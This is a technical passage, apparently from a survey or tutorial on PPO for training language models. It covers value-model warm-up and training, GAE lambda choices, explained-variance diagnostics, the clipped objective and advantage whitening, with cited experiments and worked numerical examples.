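$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\hat{V}_t - V(s_t)\big)}{\mathrm{Var}\big(\hat{V}_t\big)}$$

The score is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a constant prediction. Without warm-up, the value model in *T1* started at −33.6 and was below zero at 30 of the 58 logged steps. With warm-up, it never fell below zero and settled between 0.71 and 0.86. The runs used $\lambda = 1$, so the advantage is the target minus the prediction. At a score of −33.6, the variance of the advantage was about 35 times that of the returns, far worse than with a constant baseline, which would have left the variance unchanged.

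Explained variance measures only the value model's predictions. *EVPO* (2026) tested the effect on the policy more directly in two grid puzzles, Sokoban and FrozenLake. In one version, the value model trained alone for 200 steps before the policy's first update. In another, the two trained together from the start, but the advantage calculation used the batch's mean return instead of the value predictions for the first 50 steps in Sokoban and the first 25 in FrozenLake.

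Both versions did better than ordinary PPO. The version with the mean return gives the value model no extra training before the policy starts to learn, so its gain suggests that ignoring the early predictions is enough to help. However, the comparisons used the same random seed for each version, and results on small puzzles may not hold for long reasoning tasks.

In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, to check whether an algorithm could reach nearly full reward. They report that warm-up brought no benefit in this case, so they updated the policy and the value model together from the first iteration.

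Several features of this test would make the value model's starting point less important. Its learning rate was ten times the policy's, and the run lasted 1,500 iterations, so the value model had time to recover from a poor start. The initial setting of $\lambda = 1$ also kept errors in its predictions from biasing the gradient. In their larger experiments, with up to 40,300 problems and models of up to 30 billion parameters, Qi and colleagues warmed up the value model for 15 iterations. They do not report those runs without warm-up, so their results show that it is not always necessary but do not contradict its use in larger runs.

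Their method also prevents predictions outside the range of possible rewards. It passes the head's output $z$ through a function that flattens out at both ends:

$$V(s_t) = \frac{R_{\max} + R_{\min}}{2} + \frac{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}{\pi} \, \arctan z$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, a new head that outputs about 0 predicts 0.5 everywhere. The same bounding function would turn the copied reward model's outputs of −4.87 and 0.24 into about 0.06 and 0.57. These predictions would be in range but would still rise towards the end of the response, so bounding the outputs would not by itself remove the bias against long responses.

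The length of warm-up varies widely. *EasyPPO* (2026) uses 30 steps for each of three tasks, Qi and colleagues use 15 iterations, and *EVPO* uses 200 steps. These numbers are hard to compare because a step can contain very different amounts of data.

The choice of warm-up data also affects the value model's accuracy. *Knowing When to Ask* builds its warm-up set from the starting model's own responses, grouped by outcome so that the value model trains on both questions the starting model can answer and questions it cannot. With this set, the predicted chances of success differed from the actual success rates by an average of 0.043, compared with 0.137 with randomly chosen data and 0.238 without warm-up.

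*S3AC* (2026) compared two pretraining sets for a value model with 35 billion parameters. One contained responses from policies of different strengths, and the other contained only responses from the starting policy. Pretraining on the broader set gave more accurate predictions early in policy training, perhaps because the value model had already seen the kind of responses that an improved policy would write. The gap narrowed as the value model pretrained on the narrower set learned from new responses. The two sets also differed in size, so breadth may not explain the whole gap.

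A new head can slow this training. In *S3AC*, the head had 2,048 parameters but accounted for over 99% of the squared length of the gradient in the first ten updates. If the system clips the whole gradient to a fixed length, the head's large gradient also shrinks the update to the transformer beneath it. Reducing the standard deviation of the head's initial weights from 0.01 to about 0.0005 lowered the early value loss from 0.72 to 0.45.

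## Updating the value model alongside the policy

However the value model is initialised, it has to keep learning while the policy changes, because it predicts the current policy's returns. In the earlier example of a half-written answer, the policy had a 60% chance of finishing with a score of 3 and a 40% chance of finishing with −1, so the expected score was 1.4. If training raises the chance of the good ending to 80%, the expected score rises to 2.2, even with the same text and reward model. A value model that had stopped learning would still predict 1.4.

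Besta and colleagues estimate that updating the value model alongside the policy doubles the computation of the training stage. It also takes a lot of memory, because the optimiser stores statistics for a second large network.

### One update in order

The order of steps varies a little between systems. NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL* describes the order used in NeMo RL, the company's open training library. After the policy generates its responses and the system scores them, the value model predicts values for the batch in one pass. The system stores these predictions, $V_{\text{old}}(s_t)$, and keeps them fixed for the rest of the step.

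GAE then combines the rewards with the stored predictions to give an advantage for each token. Adding the stored prediction back to the advantage gives the value target, the number that the value model should have predicted:

$$\hat{V}_t = \hat{A}_t + V_{\text{old}}(s_t)$$

The value model trains on these targets by minimising the squared error, averaged over all the response tokens in the batch:

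$$\mathcal{L}_V(\phi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\big(V_\phi(s_t) - \hat{V}_t\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the value model's parameters. The four-token example has these targets:

| Token | Old prediction | Target at λ = 0.95 | Target at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.845 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.879 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.957 | 0.97 |
| 4 (end of text) | 0.7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

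All four targets are above the old predictions, so the update raises the predictions. Before the first update, the gap between target and prediction at each token is the token's advantage. A batch with large advantages therefore has a large value loss.

At $\lambda = 1$, the target is the observed return, and *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2025) gives the loss in that form. A single return is a noisy target. From the half-written answer, the policy scores either 3 or −1, while the expected return is 1.4. But the mean of a set of returns minimises the average squared distance to them, so over many responses the loss pulls the prediction towards the expected return.

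The system usually splits the batch into minibatches and may go through the whole batch several times. Huang and colleagues treat the batch as one minibatch, so their four passes give four value updates. Qi and colleagues also make four updates, but in a single pass over 1,024 responses in minibatches of 256. The targets stay the same throughout these updates.

NeMo RL completes all the value updates before updating the policy, to avoid repeatedly moving the two networks in and out of GPU memory. Yuan and colleagues' algorithm updates both networks on each minibatch. If the networks are separate, the order makes no difference to the policy, because the system has already computed the advantages from the old predictions. The new predictions first affect the policy in the next batch.

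The system then discards the batch because its returns came from the policy before the update. Training on them for longer would fit the value model to the old policy instead of the current one.

### Learning rate, loss weight and value clipping

The value model often has a higher learning rate than the policy. Yuan and colleagues used $1 \times 10^{-6}$ for the policy and twice that for the value model, while Qi and colleagues gave the value model ten times the policy's rate. The example configuration in NVIDIA's guide sets the value model's rate to $2 \times 10^{-6}$, with a note that this rate is typically higher than the policy's. Huang and colleagues, however, used $3 \times 10^{-6}$ for both.

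Many implementations also multiply the value loss by a coefficient, such as 0.1 in the TL;DR reproduction and 0.4 in NVIDIA's example. If the policy and the value model share a network, this coefficient strongly affects how much the value loss changes the shared layers. It has much less effect if the networks are separate. Both recipes use a version of the Adam optimiser, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, so a constant factor in the loss nearly cancels. The coefficient can still matter if the gradients are very small or if the system clips the gradient norm before the Adam step. The learning rate controls the size of the value model's updates more directly.

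Value clipping limits how far a prediction can move while the system trains on one batch. It copies the idea of PPO's clipping rule for the policy. NVIDIA's guide gives the loss for one token as

$$\mathcal{L}_V = \tfrac{1}{2}\max\Big(\big(V_\phi - \hat{V}\big)^2,\; \big(V_{\text{clip}} - \hat{V}\big)^2\Big), \qquad V_{\text{clip}} = \mathrm{clamp}\big(V_\phi,\; V_{\text{old}} - \varepsilon,\; V_{\text{old}} + \varepsilon\big)$$

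The clamp function replaces a prediction that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its old value with the nearest value in the allowed range. In the four-token example, the third token has an old prediction of 0.4 and a target of 0.957. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, clipping has no effect until the prediction reaches 0.6, about a third of the way to the target. Beyond that, the clipped error is the larger of the two and no longer depends on $V_\phi$, so the gradient is zero and this token's loss no longer raises the prediction. If the prediction instead moves away from the target, the unclipped error is larger, and the gradient still pulls the prediction back.

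The policy's clipping rule applies to a ratio of probabilities, but $\varepsilon$ here is in units of reward, so the same setting can restrict updates much more in one system than in another. NVIDIA's example rescales its rewards to lie between −1 and 1, which makes 0.2 a tenth of the range. Huang and colleagues also used 0.2, with reward models whose scores had a standard deviation between 1.4 and 1.9. The reward model's output of −4.87 early in the logged summary was 5.5 points below the final score. A value model that starts with an error of that size needs about 28 batches to correct it in steps of 0.2, which is a short delay in a run of 1,950 batches but a serious one in a run of a few hundred.

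NVIDIA's guide explains that clipping stops the value function from changing too much in one update, but gives no measurements of its effect. Clipping is off by default in the library but on in the example configuration. It also slows the value model's learning, which already has to keep up with a changing policy.

### Why some targets contain the model's own errors

At $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$, the target depends only on the rewards. At lower $\lambda$, part of it comes from the value model's own old predictions. Substituting the GAE recursion into the target gives, at $\gamma = 1$,

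$$\hat{V}_t = r_t + (1-\lambda)\,V_{\text{old}}(s_{t+1}) + \lambda\,\hat{V}_{t+1}$$

The first token's target in the example is therefore $-0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.6 + 0.95 \times 0.879 = 0.845$. The second token's target contains the old prediction for the third, and so on to the end of the response. The targets at $\lambda = 0.95$ are lower than the observed returns because these old predictions were too low.

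In a four-token response the effect is small. At the first token of a 53-token summary with $\lambda = 0.95$, however, the final reward has a weight of only 7% in the target, and old predictions have the other 93%. If those predictions are wrong, the value model mostly learns to reproduce its errors.

The value model eventually recovers, because the last token's target is always a real reward. To see how long this can take, suppose every response earns a reward of 1 at its last token, and the value model starts by predicting 0 everywhere and fits its targets perfectly after each batch. The table gives its predictions at two positions.

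| Batches | First token of a 53-token summary, λ = 0.95 | 1,000 tokens before the last, λ = 0.95 | Either position, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| 70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The correction spreads backwards from the end by about $1/(1-\lambda)$ tokens per batch, or 20 tokens at $\lambda = 0.95$. Actual speeds will differ because a real value model doesn't fit its targets perfectly, and changing its prediction at one position also changes its predictions at others. Still, this rate may explain why early RLHF systems could use the same $\lambda$ for everything when they wrote short summaries, and why this became a problem with long chains of thought.

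### Separate λ values for the policy and the value model

Yuan and colleagues proposed decoupled GAE, which gives the value targets their own $\lambda$, set to 1, while the policy's advantages keep a lower one. The system runs the GAE recursion twice over the same stored predictions, once for the advantages and once for the targets, which adds almost no computation.

Their case rests partly on the decay just described. They also question whether the value model needs the noise reduction that a lower $\lambda$ provides. In simulated robotics and video games, where $\lambda = 0.95$ became the standard choice, rewards accumulate over the whole episode and the total varies a lot, whereas a language model usually gets one reward for the whole response. A lower $\lambda$ can also make training the value model unstable, because the targets shift whenever the value model changes. With $\lambda =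 1$, fitting it is ordinary regression on fixed data.

The policy still benefits from a lower $\lambda$, possibly because the value model's regression loss tolerates noisy data better than the policy gradient does.

The paper also gives a derivation, but it does not establish the intended conclusion that the policy can use any value function in GAE without extra bias. The derivation removes the baseline prediction, $V(s_t)$, but the predictions for later states remain in the advantage. At $\lambda < 1$, errors in those predictions can bias the gradient, as the two-state example showed. A better reason to train the value model on full returns is that they are unbiased targets for the true value function, which the policy's GAE needs estimated accurately whichever $\lambda$ it uses.

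Their experiments leave the size of the benefit unclear. The version without separate $\lambda$ values scored 12.5 points lower on AIME than the full method but, as noted earlier, it may have used $\lambda = 1$ for both networks. If so, the value targets were full returns in both versions, and the gap comes only from the difference in the policy's $\lambda$.

### A controlled test of the value model

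Qi and colleagues isolate the effect of the value targets more clearly. Their starting policy, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, can already solve all 1,460 problems in their main test, so if training fails to reach nearly full reward, the likely cause is the method rather than a lack of ability. To check generalisation, they also measured accuracy on the 2025 AIME problems, averaged over 32 attempts at each.

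The experiments began with VeRL's default PPO settings and changed one component at a time, keeping each change for the later tests. Ordinary PPO improved at first and then collapsed, even at $\lambda = 1$. Training became stable when the clipping rule was changed to limit the change in each token's probability instead of the ratio between the new and old probabilities. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.99 for both networks made training unstable again. The later tests kept this setting as a stress test for the value model, because the value model's errors can bias the policy gradient only when $\lambda$ is below 1.

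In the unstable run, the value model predicted values outside the reward range of 0 to 1. The first remedy was to bound the predictions with the arctangent function described in the previous section. With the bound, the predictions stayed in range and the training reward approached 1.

Bounding also helped in a larger run on about 40,300 problems, where removing the bound slowed the rise in training reward and lowered accuracy on AIME 2025. The method requires a known range of rewards, which Qi and colleagues list as a limitation. A checker that returns 0 or 1 has a known range, but a learned reward model does not. The validation scores of the 1-billion-parameter reward models in the TL;DR reproduction ranged from about −5.5 to 8.3 on average, and a policy trained to raise the score may find responses that score beyond that range. The KL penalties also change the range of possible returns.

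The next change set $\lambda$ to 1 for the value targets only, so that every token's target was the final reward. The policy kept $\lambda = 0.99$. Training became more stable and the reward rose faster. Because only the targets changed, this is better evidence for separate $\lambda$ values than the comparison in the 2025 paper. However, the test was small and the value model already had bounded outputs, so the benefit could be larger or smaller with unbounded outputs.

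### How explained variance can mislead

Qi and colleagues found that when the targets used $\lambda = 0.99$, explained variance could approach 1, the score for a perfect fit, while policy training was unstable. These targets consist largely of the value model's old predictions, so the value model can match them easily without learning to predict actual outcomes.

Suppose responses to every prompt have a 50% chance of success, but the value model predicts 0.2 at every token for half of the prompts and 0.8 for the other half. With $\lambda = 0.99$ and $n$ tokens still to come, the target is the model's prediction plus $0.99^n$ times the difference between the final reward and that prediction. The table compares the two ways of measuring explained variance before the value model is trained on the batch.

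| Tokens still to come | Explained variance against targets at λ = 0.99 | Explained variance against actual rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| 100 | 0.35 | −0.36 |
| 300 | 0.99 | −0.36 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | −0.36 |

Most tokens in a long response are hundreds of tokens from the end, so the explained variance averaged over the whole response would look excellent even though the predictions are worse than a constant. Measuring explained variance against the observed return, whatever targets the value model trains on, solves this problem. When Qi and colleagues switched to full-return targets, the score became more realistic.

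A value model can also have problems despite scoring well against real returns. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Li²SAO* that it can reduce its loss just by learning which prompts are easy, while giving the same value to successful and unsuccessful responses. Suppose the policy solves half of the prompts 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A value model that predicts 0.9 and 0.1 respectively throughout each response has an explained variance of 0.64. It is a useful per-prompt baseline but contains no information about which tokens helped. To prevent this, they subtract the average reward of several responses to the same prompt from the targets during early training, so that the value model can only reduce its loss by learning what separates good responses from bad ones.

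Explained variance is also unaffected by any error that is the same in every state, because adding a constant to every prediction doesn't change the variance of the errors. A value model whose predictions are all 2 points too high can still have an explained variance of 1. We saw earlier that such an error makes the policy less likely to end its responses when $\lambda$ is low. Comparing the mean prediction with the mean return would reveal the error, and NeMo RL logs both.

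Even a real improvement in the value model's accuracy may not help the policy. Qi and colleagues gave the value model, but not the policy, the reference answer to each problem. This is legitimate, because the answer depends only on the prompt and the value model is not needed after training. Explained variance rose in all their tests of such extra information, but the effect on the policy varied:

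- On the small problem set, the policy learned faster but its accuracy on AIME 2025 peaked earlier, which suggests overfitting.
- On the large problem set, both training speed and AIME accuracy improved.
- On open-ended tasks graded by a language model, giving the value model the grading criteria did not improve the policy's performance.

### When the value model falls behind the policy

A value model always learns from responses generated by an earlier policy, so some delay is unavoidable. If the policy is improving, this delay makes the predicted returns too low. Suppose the policy's success rate rises from 50% to 60% while the value model still predicts 0.5. At $\lambda = 1$, the average advantage is 0.1 instead of 0, so training reinforces even average tokens. In the logs, the mean return rises above the mean prediction. If the delay differs between prompts or positions, explained variance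 also falls.

Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, tried to reduce this lag in a setting where it is especially harmful. Their system, SAO, trains models to use tools over many turns. Generation and training run at the same time, so the policy can change partway through a response. SAO samples only one response per prompt and relies on the value model for its baseline.

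SAO updates the value model twice for each policy update. Explained variance became clearly higher after about 400 steps than in a run with one value update per policy update. SAO also gives the value model five times the policy's learning rate, trains it on full returns and pretrains it on a large set of responses.

The value model also had much larger gradients than the policy. Hou and colleagues traced most of this to the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text. They froze these layers and trained only the rest of the network, assuming the pretrained attention layers could already identify the relevant earlier tokens. This made the gradients smaller and smoother.

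The table shows the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on two sets of competition mathematics problems.

| Value-model training | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| Two updates, attention frozen | 97.3 | 74.8 |
| One update, attention frozen | 95.0 | 69.8 |
| Two updates, all layers trained | 90.6 | 74.5 |

The second update made a clear difference on BeyondAIME, while freezing the attention layers helped mainly on AIME 2025. It is hard to see why each change should matter mainly on one of two similar tests. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the second update's 2.3-point gain there is less than one problem. The paper averages over repeated evaluations of each trained model, but this doesn't measure how much the results would vary if training were repeated. Hou and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to smaller models or to RLHF without tool use.

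Bai and colleagues rebuilt SAO without its value pretraining, which depends on data and a model that are not public. They started the value model from a 4-billion-parameter policy and trained it alone for 10 steps. When policy training began, the value model's explained variance was still about −3 on ordinary mathematics problems and −5 on problems where the policy could run Python code. It reached zero by about step 30 on the ordinary problems and step 36 on the Python problems. On the Python problems, it then rose from about 0.1 at step 50 to 0.4 at step 200.

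In both tasks, the policy at first learned more slowly than one trained with group averages as its baseline. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the inaccurate value model. This explanation fits the timing in tool use, where the policy was behind from the start and began to catch up as explained variance rose. It fits less well in ordinary mathematics, where the policy fell behind only after about step 50, when explained variance was already positive. By then, the value model may have learned which prompts were easy but not which tokens mattered, though the paper doesn't test this directly.

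Training on responses from earlier policies adds to the value model's lag, because the model is trained to predict the returns of those policies. NVIDIA's guide recommends using responses at most one policy update old in its asynchronous mode, because older ones increase the bias in GAE.

### When the reward model changes

Standard RLHF keeps the reward model fixed, but some methods replace it during training because its scores become less reliable as the policy changes. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) periodically retrain the reward model on the same human comparisons, giving more weight to responses that the current policy is more likely to generate.

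When the reward model is replaced, the value model still predicts the old rewards. The two reward models may even use different zero points, since the preference comparisons they are trained on don't determine a zero point. Ackermann and colleagues therefore reset the value model's parameters whenever they change the reward model. They also reset the optimiser's statistics, which describe gradients from training on the old rewards.

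To check whether the reset itself affects performance, they trained a 1-billion-parameter summarisation policy with the reset but without changing the reward model or the KL penalty. A larger reward model, standing in for human judges, preferred its summaries to the reference summaries 60.0% of the time, compared with 59.6% for ordinary PPO. The reset made no detectable difference, since each result comes from a single run and PPO's win rate had a standard deviation of 2.7 points over three runs in the paper's main experiments. The full method, with three stages of training, reached 71.7%.

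After the reset, the value model is inaccurate again until it has learned from new returns. Ackermann and colleagues compared replacing the reward model after every 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000 responses. Longer intervals gave a better final policy and higher quality at the same distance from the starting policy. The researchers suspect that with short intervals the policy spends too much of its training with an inaccurate value model.

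## How advantages enter the policy update

In the simplest policy gradient, each advantage multiplies the gradient of its token's log-probability. PPO follows this rule for the first gradient step on a batch, then limits how far later steps can move each token's probability. Many implementations also rescale, or "whiten", the advantages before the first step, but researchers disagree about whether this helps.

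### The clipped objective

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO as a simpler replacement for trust-region policy optimisation. It measures how much training has changed a token's probability since the policy generated the batch:

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

The policy's parameters then change so as to increase the clipped objective:

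$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With the common setting $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the range is 0.8 to 1.2.

Before the first step, every ratio is 1 and the gradient is $\hat{A}_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$, as in the simplest policy gradient. To make the ratios start at 1, Huang and colleagues switch off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same policy would give a token slightly different probabilities on each pass.

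The sign of the advantage sets the direction of the change and determines which limit applies:

| Advantage | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | raises the probability | raises the probability | no gradient |
| Negative | no gradient | lowers the probability | lowers the probability |

Suppose a token had a probability of 0.2 when the policy sampled it. Its own term in the objective pushes the probability up until it reaches 0.24 if the advantage is positive, or down until it reaches 0.16 if the advantage is negative. The minimum in the formula keeps the gradient active when the probability has moved the wrong way, so if the advantage is positive and the probability has dropped to 0.1, the term still pushes it back up.

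The policy update weights each token's log-probability gradient by its advantage. In the four-token example at $\lambda = 0.95$, the third token's advantage of 0.557 is twice the second token's 0.279, so its gradient gets twice the weight. A larger advantage usually brings a token to its limit in fewer steps, but doesn't change the limit.

Even with clipping, a token's ratio can move past 1.2 after its own gradient has stopped, because updates for other tokens change the same policy parameters.

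Clipping the probability ratio lets common tokens change far more in absolute probability than rare ones. With limits of 0.8 and 1.2, a token with an old probability of 0.9 can fall to 0.72 before clipping takes effect, and it can never reach the upper limit. A token with an old probability of 0.001 is clipped at 0.0008 or 0.0012. Qi and colleagues stabilised training by replacing the limits with $1 \pm \varepsilon / \pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)$, which allows every token the same absolute change in probability.

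### Several steps with the same advantages

The system computes the advantages once per batch and holds them fixed for every gradient step on that batch. They enter the objective as constants, which *EasyPPO* marks in its formula with a stop-gradient operator. If gradients did flow through the advantages and the policy shared parameters with the value model, training could increase the objective by changing the value predictions instead of improving the policy.

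Taking several steps makes better use of each batch, but after the first step the policy differs from the one that generated the responses. The ratio corrects for this difference. PPO applies it one token at a time because a ratio for the whole response would vary enormously. The per-token ratio leaves two errors uncorrected, because the new policy would reach the earlier states with different probabilities and the advantages still describe how the *old* policy finished the response. Both errors are small while the two policies are close, so PPO also needs clipping to help keep them close.

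The earlier choice between two responses shows what happens without clipping. The policy gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and with a baseline of 5.5 their advantages are 0.5 and −0.5. If the batch contains equal numbers of each, the unclipped objective is

$$0.5 \times \frac{\pi(A)}{0.5} \times 0.5 \;-\; 0.5 \times \frac{\pi(B)}{0.5} \times 0.5 \;=\; \pi(A) - 0.5$$

It keeps rising until A has a probability of 1, so enough steps on this one batch would make the policy always choose A. A is the better choice here, but if noise in the rewards had reversed the two advantages, the same steps would have made the policy always choose B and never sample A again. With clipping, the steps stop raising A's probability at 0.6, or stop lowering it at 0.4 if the advantages are reversed. The next batch then supplies new advantages. At a probability of 0.6 for A, the expected reward is 5.6, so the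 advantages are now 0.4 and −0.6.

In 2017, Schulman and colleagues compared these objectives on seven simulated robot tasks with three random seeds each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The unclipped objective averaged −0.39, mainly because it did far worse than a random policy on one task. Clipping scored 0.76, 0.82 and 0.70 with $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Penalising the KL divergence from the old policy instead scored between 0.62 and 0.74.

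A much larger study of robot control supports limiting how much the policy changes. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) trained over 250,000 agents with randomly varied settings. The two methods without such a limit did worse on all five tasks, probably because they could not handle reused data.

Even with clipping, making several updates from one batch can lower rewards. *Magistral* (2025), a report on Mistral AI's reasoning model, describes training a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics with batches of 8,192 responses. Rewards were lower when the system split each batch into more than two minibatches, perhaps because later minibatches updated a policy that earlier ones had already changed. *EasyPPO* trains strictly on-policy, so every update uses responses from the current policy. If the policy takes only one step per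 batch, every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect.

### Whitening the advantages

Whitening subtracts the mean of the advantages, $\mu_A$, and divides by their standard deviation, $\sigma_A$:

$$\tilde{A}_t = \frac{\hat{A}_t - \mu_A}{\sigma_A}$$

The whitened advantages have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. (Whitening the rewards, which some early code also does, is a separate step before GAE.) If the four-token response were the whole batch, the mean would be 0.360 and the standard deviation 0.118:

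| Token | Advantage at λ = 0.95 | Minus the mean | Whitened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.345 | −0.015 | −0.13 |
| 2 | 0.279 | −0.081 | −0.69 |
| 3 | 0.557 | 0.197 | 1.67 |
| 4 (end of text) | 0.26 | −0.100 | −0.85 |

All four advantages were positive, but three are now negative. PPO would make only the third token more likely, although the response as a whole did better than the value model predicted.

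The value targets must use the original advantages. Adding the first token's whitened advantage to its old prediction would give a target of 0.37 instead of 0.845. The mean and standard deviation should cover response tokens only. Including four padding positions with an advantage of zero would make the whitened advantages 0.83, 0.50, 1.90 and 0.40, so all four would be positive again, as they were before whitening.

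Subtracting the mean advantage is equivalent to raising every token's baseline by that amount, so it leaves the average gradient almost unchanged. In a large batch, a mean far from zero usually comes from an error shared by all the value predictions, which the subtraction removes. In a batch of four tokens from one response, the mean mostly reflects how well that response happened to turn out.

Dividing the advantages by their standard deviation keeps the size of the update steady whatever the scale of the rewards. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, very large advantages can make the policy update too aggressive, and tiny ones can make it vanish. If another reward model gave scores ten times as far apart, the advantages would be about ten times as large, but their whitened values would be the same.

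The Adam optimiser already partly compensates for the scale of the advantages, as it does for the scale of the value loss, so whitening helps most when the advantage scale changes quickly from batch to batch or when the system clips the gradient before the Adam step.

Whitening can't correct the balance between the reward model's score and the KL penalty, because GAE has already combined them. In *AlpacaFarm*, a framework for testing RLHF methods with simulated human judgements, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) whitened their advantages but still needed different penalty coefficients for different reward models. They chose 0.02 with human preferences and 0.002 with simulated ones, and noted that a suitable value depends partly on the scale of the rewards. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* addresses the balance earlier, with a recommended recipe that normalises and clips the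 rewards using their running mean and variance before adding the KL penalty.

### Whole batch or minibatch

Implementations differ in which tokens they use to calculate the mean and standard deviation. Dubois and colleagues found that PPO code for language models tended to whiten each minibatch separately, and that this made training unstable when minibatches were small, though they give no measurements of the instability. They whitened over the whole batch instead, which in their final setup contained 512 responses split into minibatches of 256.

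Splitting the four-token example into two minibatches shows how it can arise. The first pair, 0.345 and 0.279, becomes 1 and −1. The second pair, 0.557 and 0.26, also becomes 1 and −1, although its difference is more than four times as large. The first token's advantage goes from slightly negative to strongly positive just because of the token it was paired with.

Real minibatches contain thousands of tokens, but these are not independent samples. At high $\lambda$, tokens in the same response have similar advantages because they share its final reward. The accuracy of the estimated mean and standard deviation therefore depends more on the number of responses than on the number of tokens.

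*Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (2021) gives some experimental support for this explanation from outside language modelling. Its method was designed to make training behave the same at every batch size, partly by adjusting advantage normalisation. This adjustment made no difference at the largest batch sizes, but at the smallest it mattered a lot in environments where estimates of the standard deviation were especially noisy.

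Whitening had little effect in other comparisons. Whitening per minibatch hardly changed the performance of the robot-control agents that Andrychowicz and colleagues trained. *Magistral* used GRPO, which replaces the value model with the average reward of several responses to each prompt, and compared whitening per minibatch, normalising among responses to the same prompt, and no normalisation. Neither test scores nor the growth in response length differed significantly. These results suggest that whitening is often unnecessary, though they don't contradict AlpacaFarm's, which concerned small minibatches.

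Dividing each batch's advantages by their standard deviation gives a batch whose advantages vary little as much total weight as one whose advantages vary a lot. Over many batches, this changes the direction of the average update as well as its size, even when each batch is large.

### The objection to whitening

Qi and colleagues call whitening fundamentally problematic. As a policy approaches its best performance, its advantages should shrink towards zero, and so should its updates. Whitening scales the remaining advantages back up to a standard deviation of 1, even if they are mostly noise.

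A simple case shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, $\lambda$ is 1, all responses have the same length, and the value model always predicts the policy's true success rate.

| Success rate | Advantage, correct | Advantage, wrong | Whitened, correct | Whitened, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| 90% | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0.33 | −3.0 |
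| 99% | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.10 | −9.9 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | −0.999 | 0.03 | −31.6 |

At a success rate of 99.9%, a failed response pushes on all its tokens more than 30 times as hard as it would at 50%. This is useful if the failure is a real mistake that the policy can learn to avoid. If the checker marked a correct answer wrong, or the policy sampled one unlucky token, the update mostly damages a policy that already works.

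Qi and colleagues designed their small test on 1,460 solvable problems to reach this stage. The range of the advantages grew during training with whitening but stayed small and steady without it. Both versions reached similar training rewards, but the one without whitening did better on the AIME 2025 problems. They attribute the difference to gentler updates once the policy had nearly fitted the training problems.

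On the set of about 40,300 problems, they started from a version of their method that worked well and added whitening back. The advantages grew again, though less than in the small test, and removing whitening brought only modest gains. They suggest this is because training had not fully converged. Their tests on larger models and on open-ended tasks removed whitening and bounded the value predictions at the same time, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated.

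Their second objection is that subtracting the mean can turn a small positive advantage negative, as in the four-token example, and that this hampers exploration. The sign change is harmless if the advantage was positive only because every prediction was too low, but it is a problem if the errors differ between prompts. Suppose the predictions are 0.4 too low for half of the tokens and correct for the rest, so the mean advantage in the batch is 0.2. A token in the accurate half with an advantage of 0.1 then ends up at −0.1 because of errors on other prompts.

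The effect of subtracting the mean on exploration is less clear. Subtracting a positive mean amounts to using a higher baseline, and higher baselines kept the policy exploring for longer in the bandit experiments of Chung and colleagues. Qi and colleagues removed the subtraction and the division together, so their results don't show which of the two caused the overfitting.

### When each practice makes sense

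Whitening is easiest to justify in ordinary RLHF with a learned reward model, because the scale of the scores is arbitrary and can change during the run, and because training usually stops long before the policy gets the highest possible score on every prompt. Whitening over the whole batch is a sensible default there. Whitening per minibatch is reasonable only if each minibatch contains many responses.

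Unwhitened advantages make more sense when a checker returns 0 or 1 and training continues until the policy solves most of its training problems. Whitening is less useful there because the reward scale is already known, and it does the most harm late in training. Without whitening, the learning rate has to suit the raw advantages, and the value model has to be accurate enough that its errors don't shift the advantages across the whole batch.

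An implementation can also subtract the batch mean without dividing by the standard deviation, which removes an error shared by the value predictions and still lets the advantages shrink as the policy improves. Dividing by a slowly changing average of past standard deviations would adapt to a new reward scale without forcing every batch to the same spread, but it would also eventually magnify small advantages.

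## Choosing λ and γ for short and long responses

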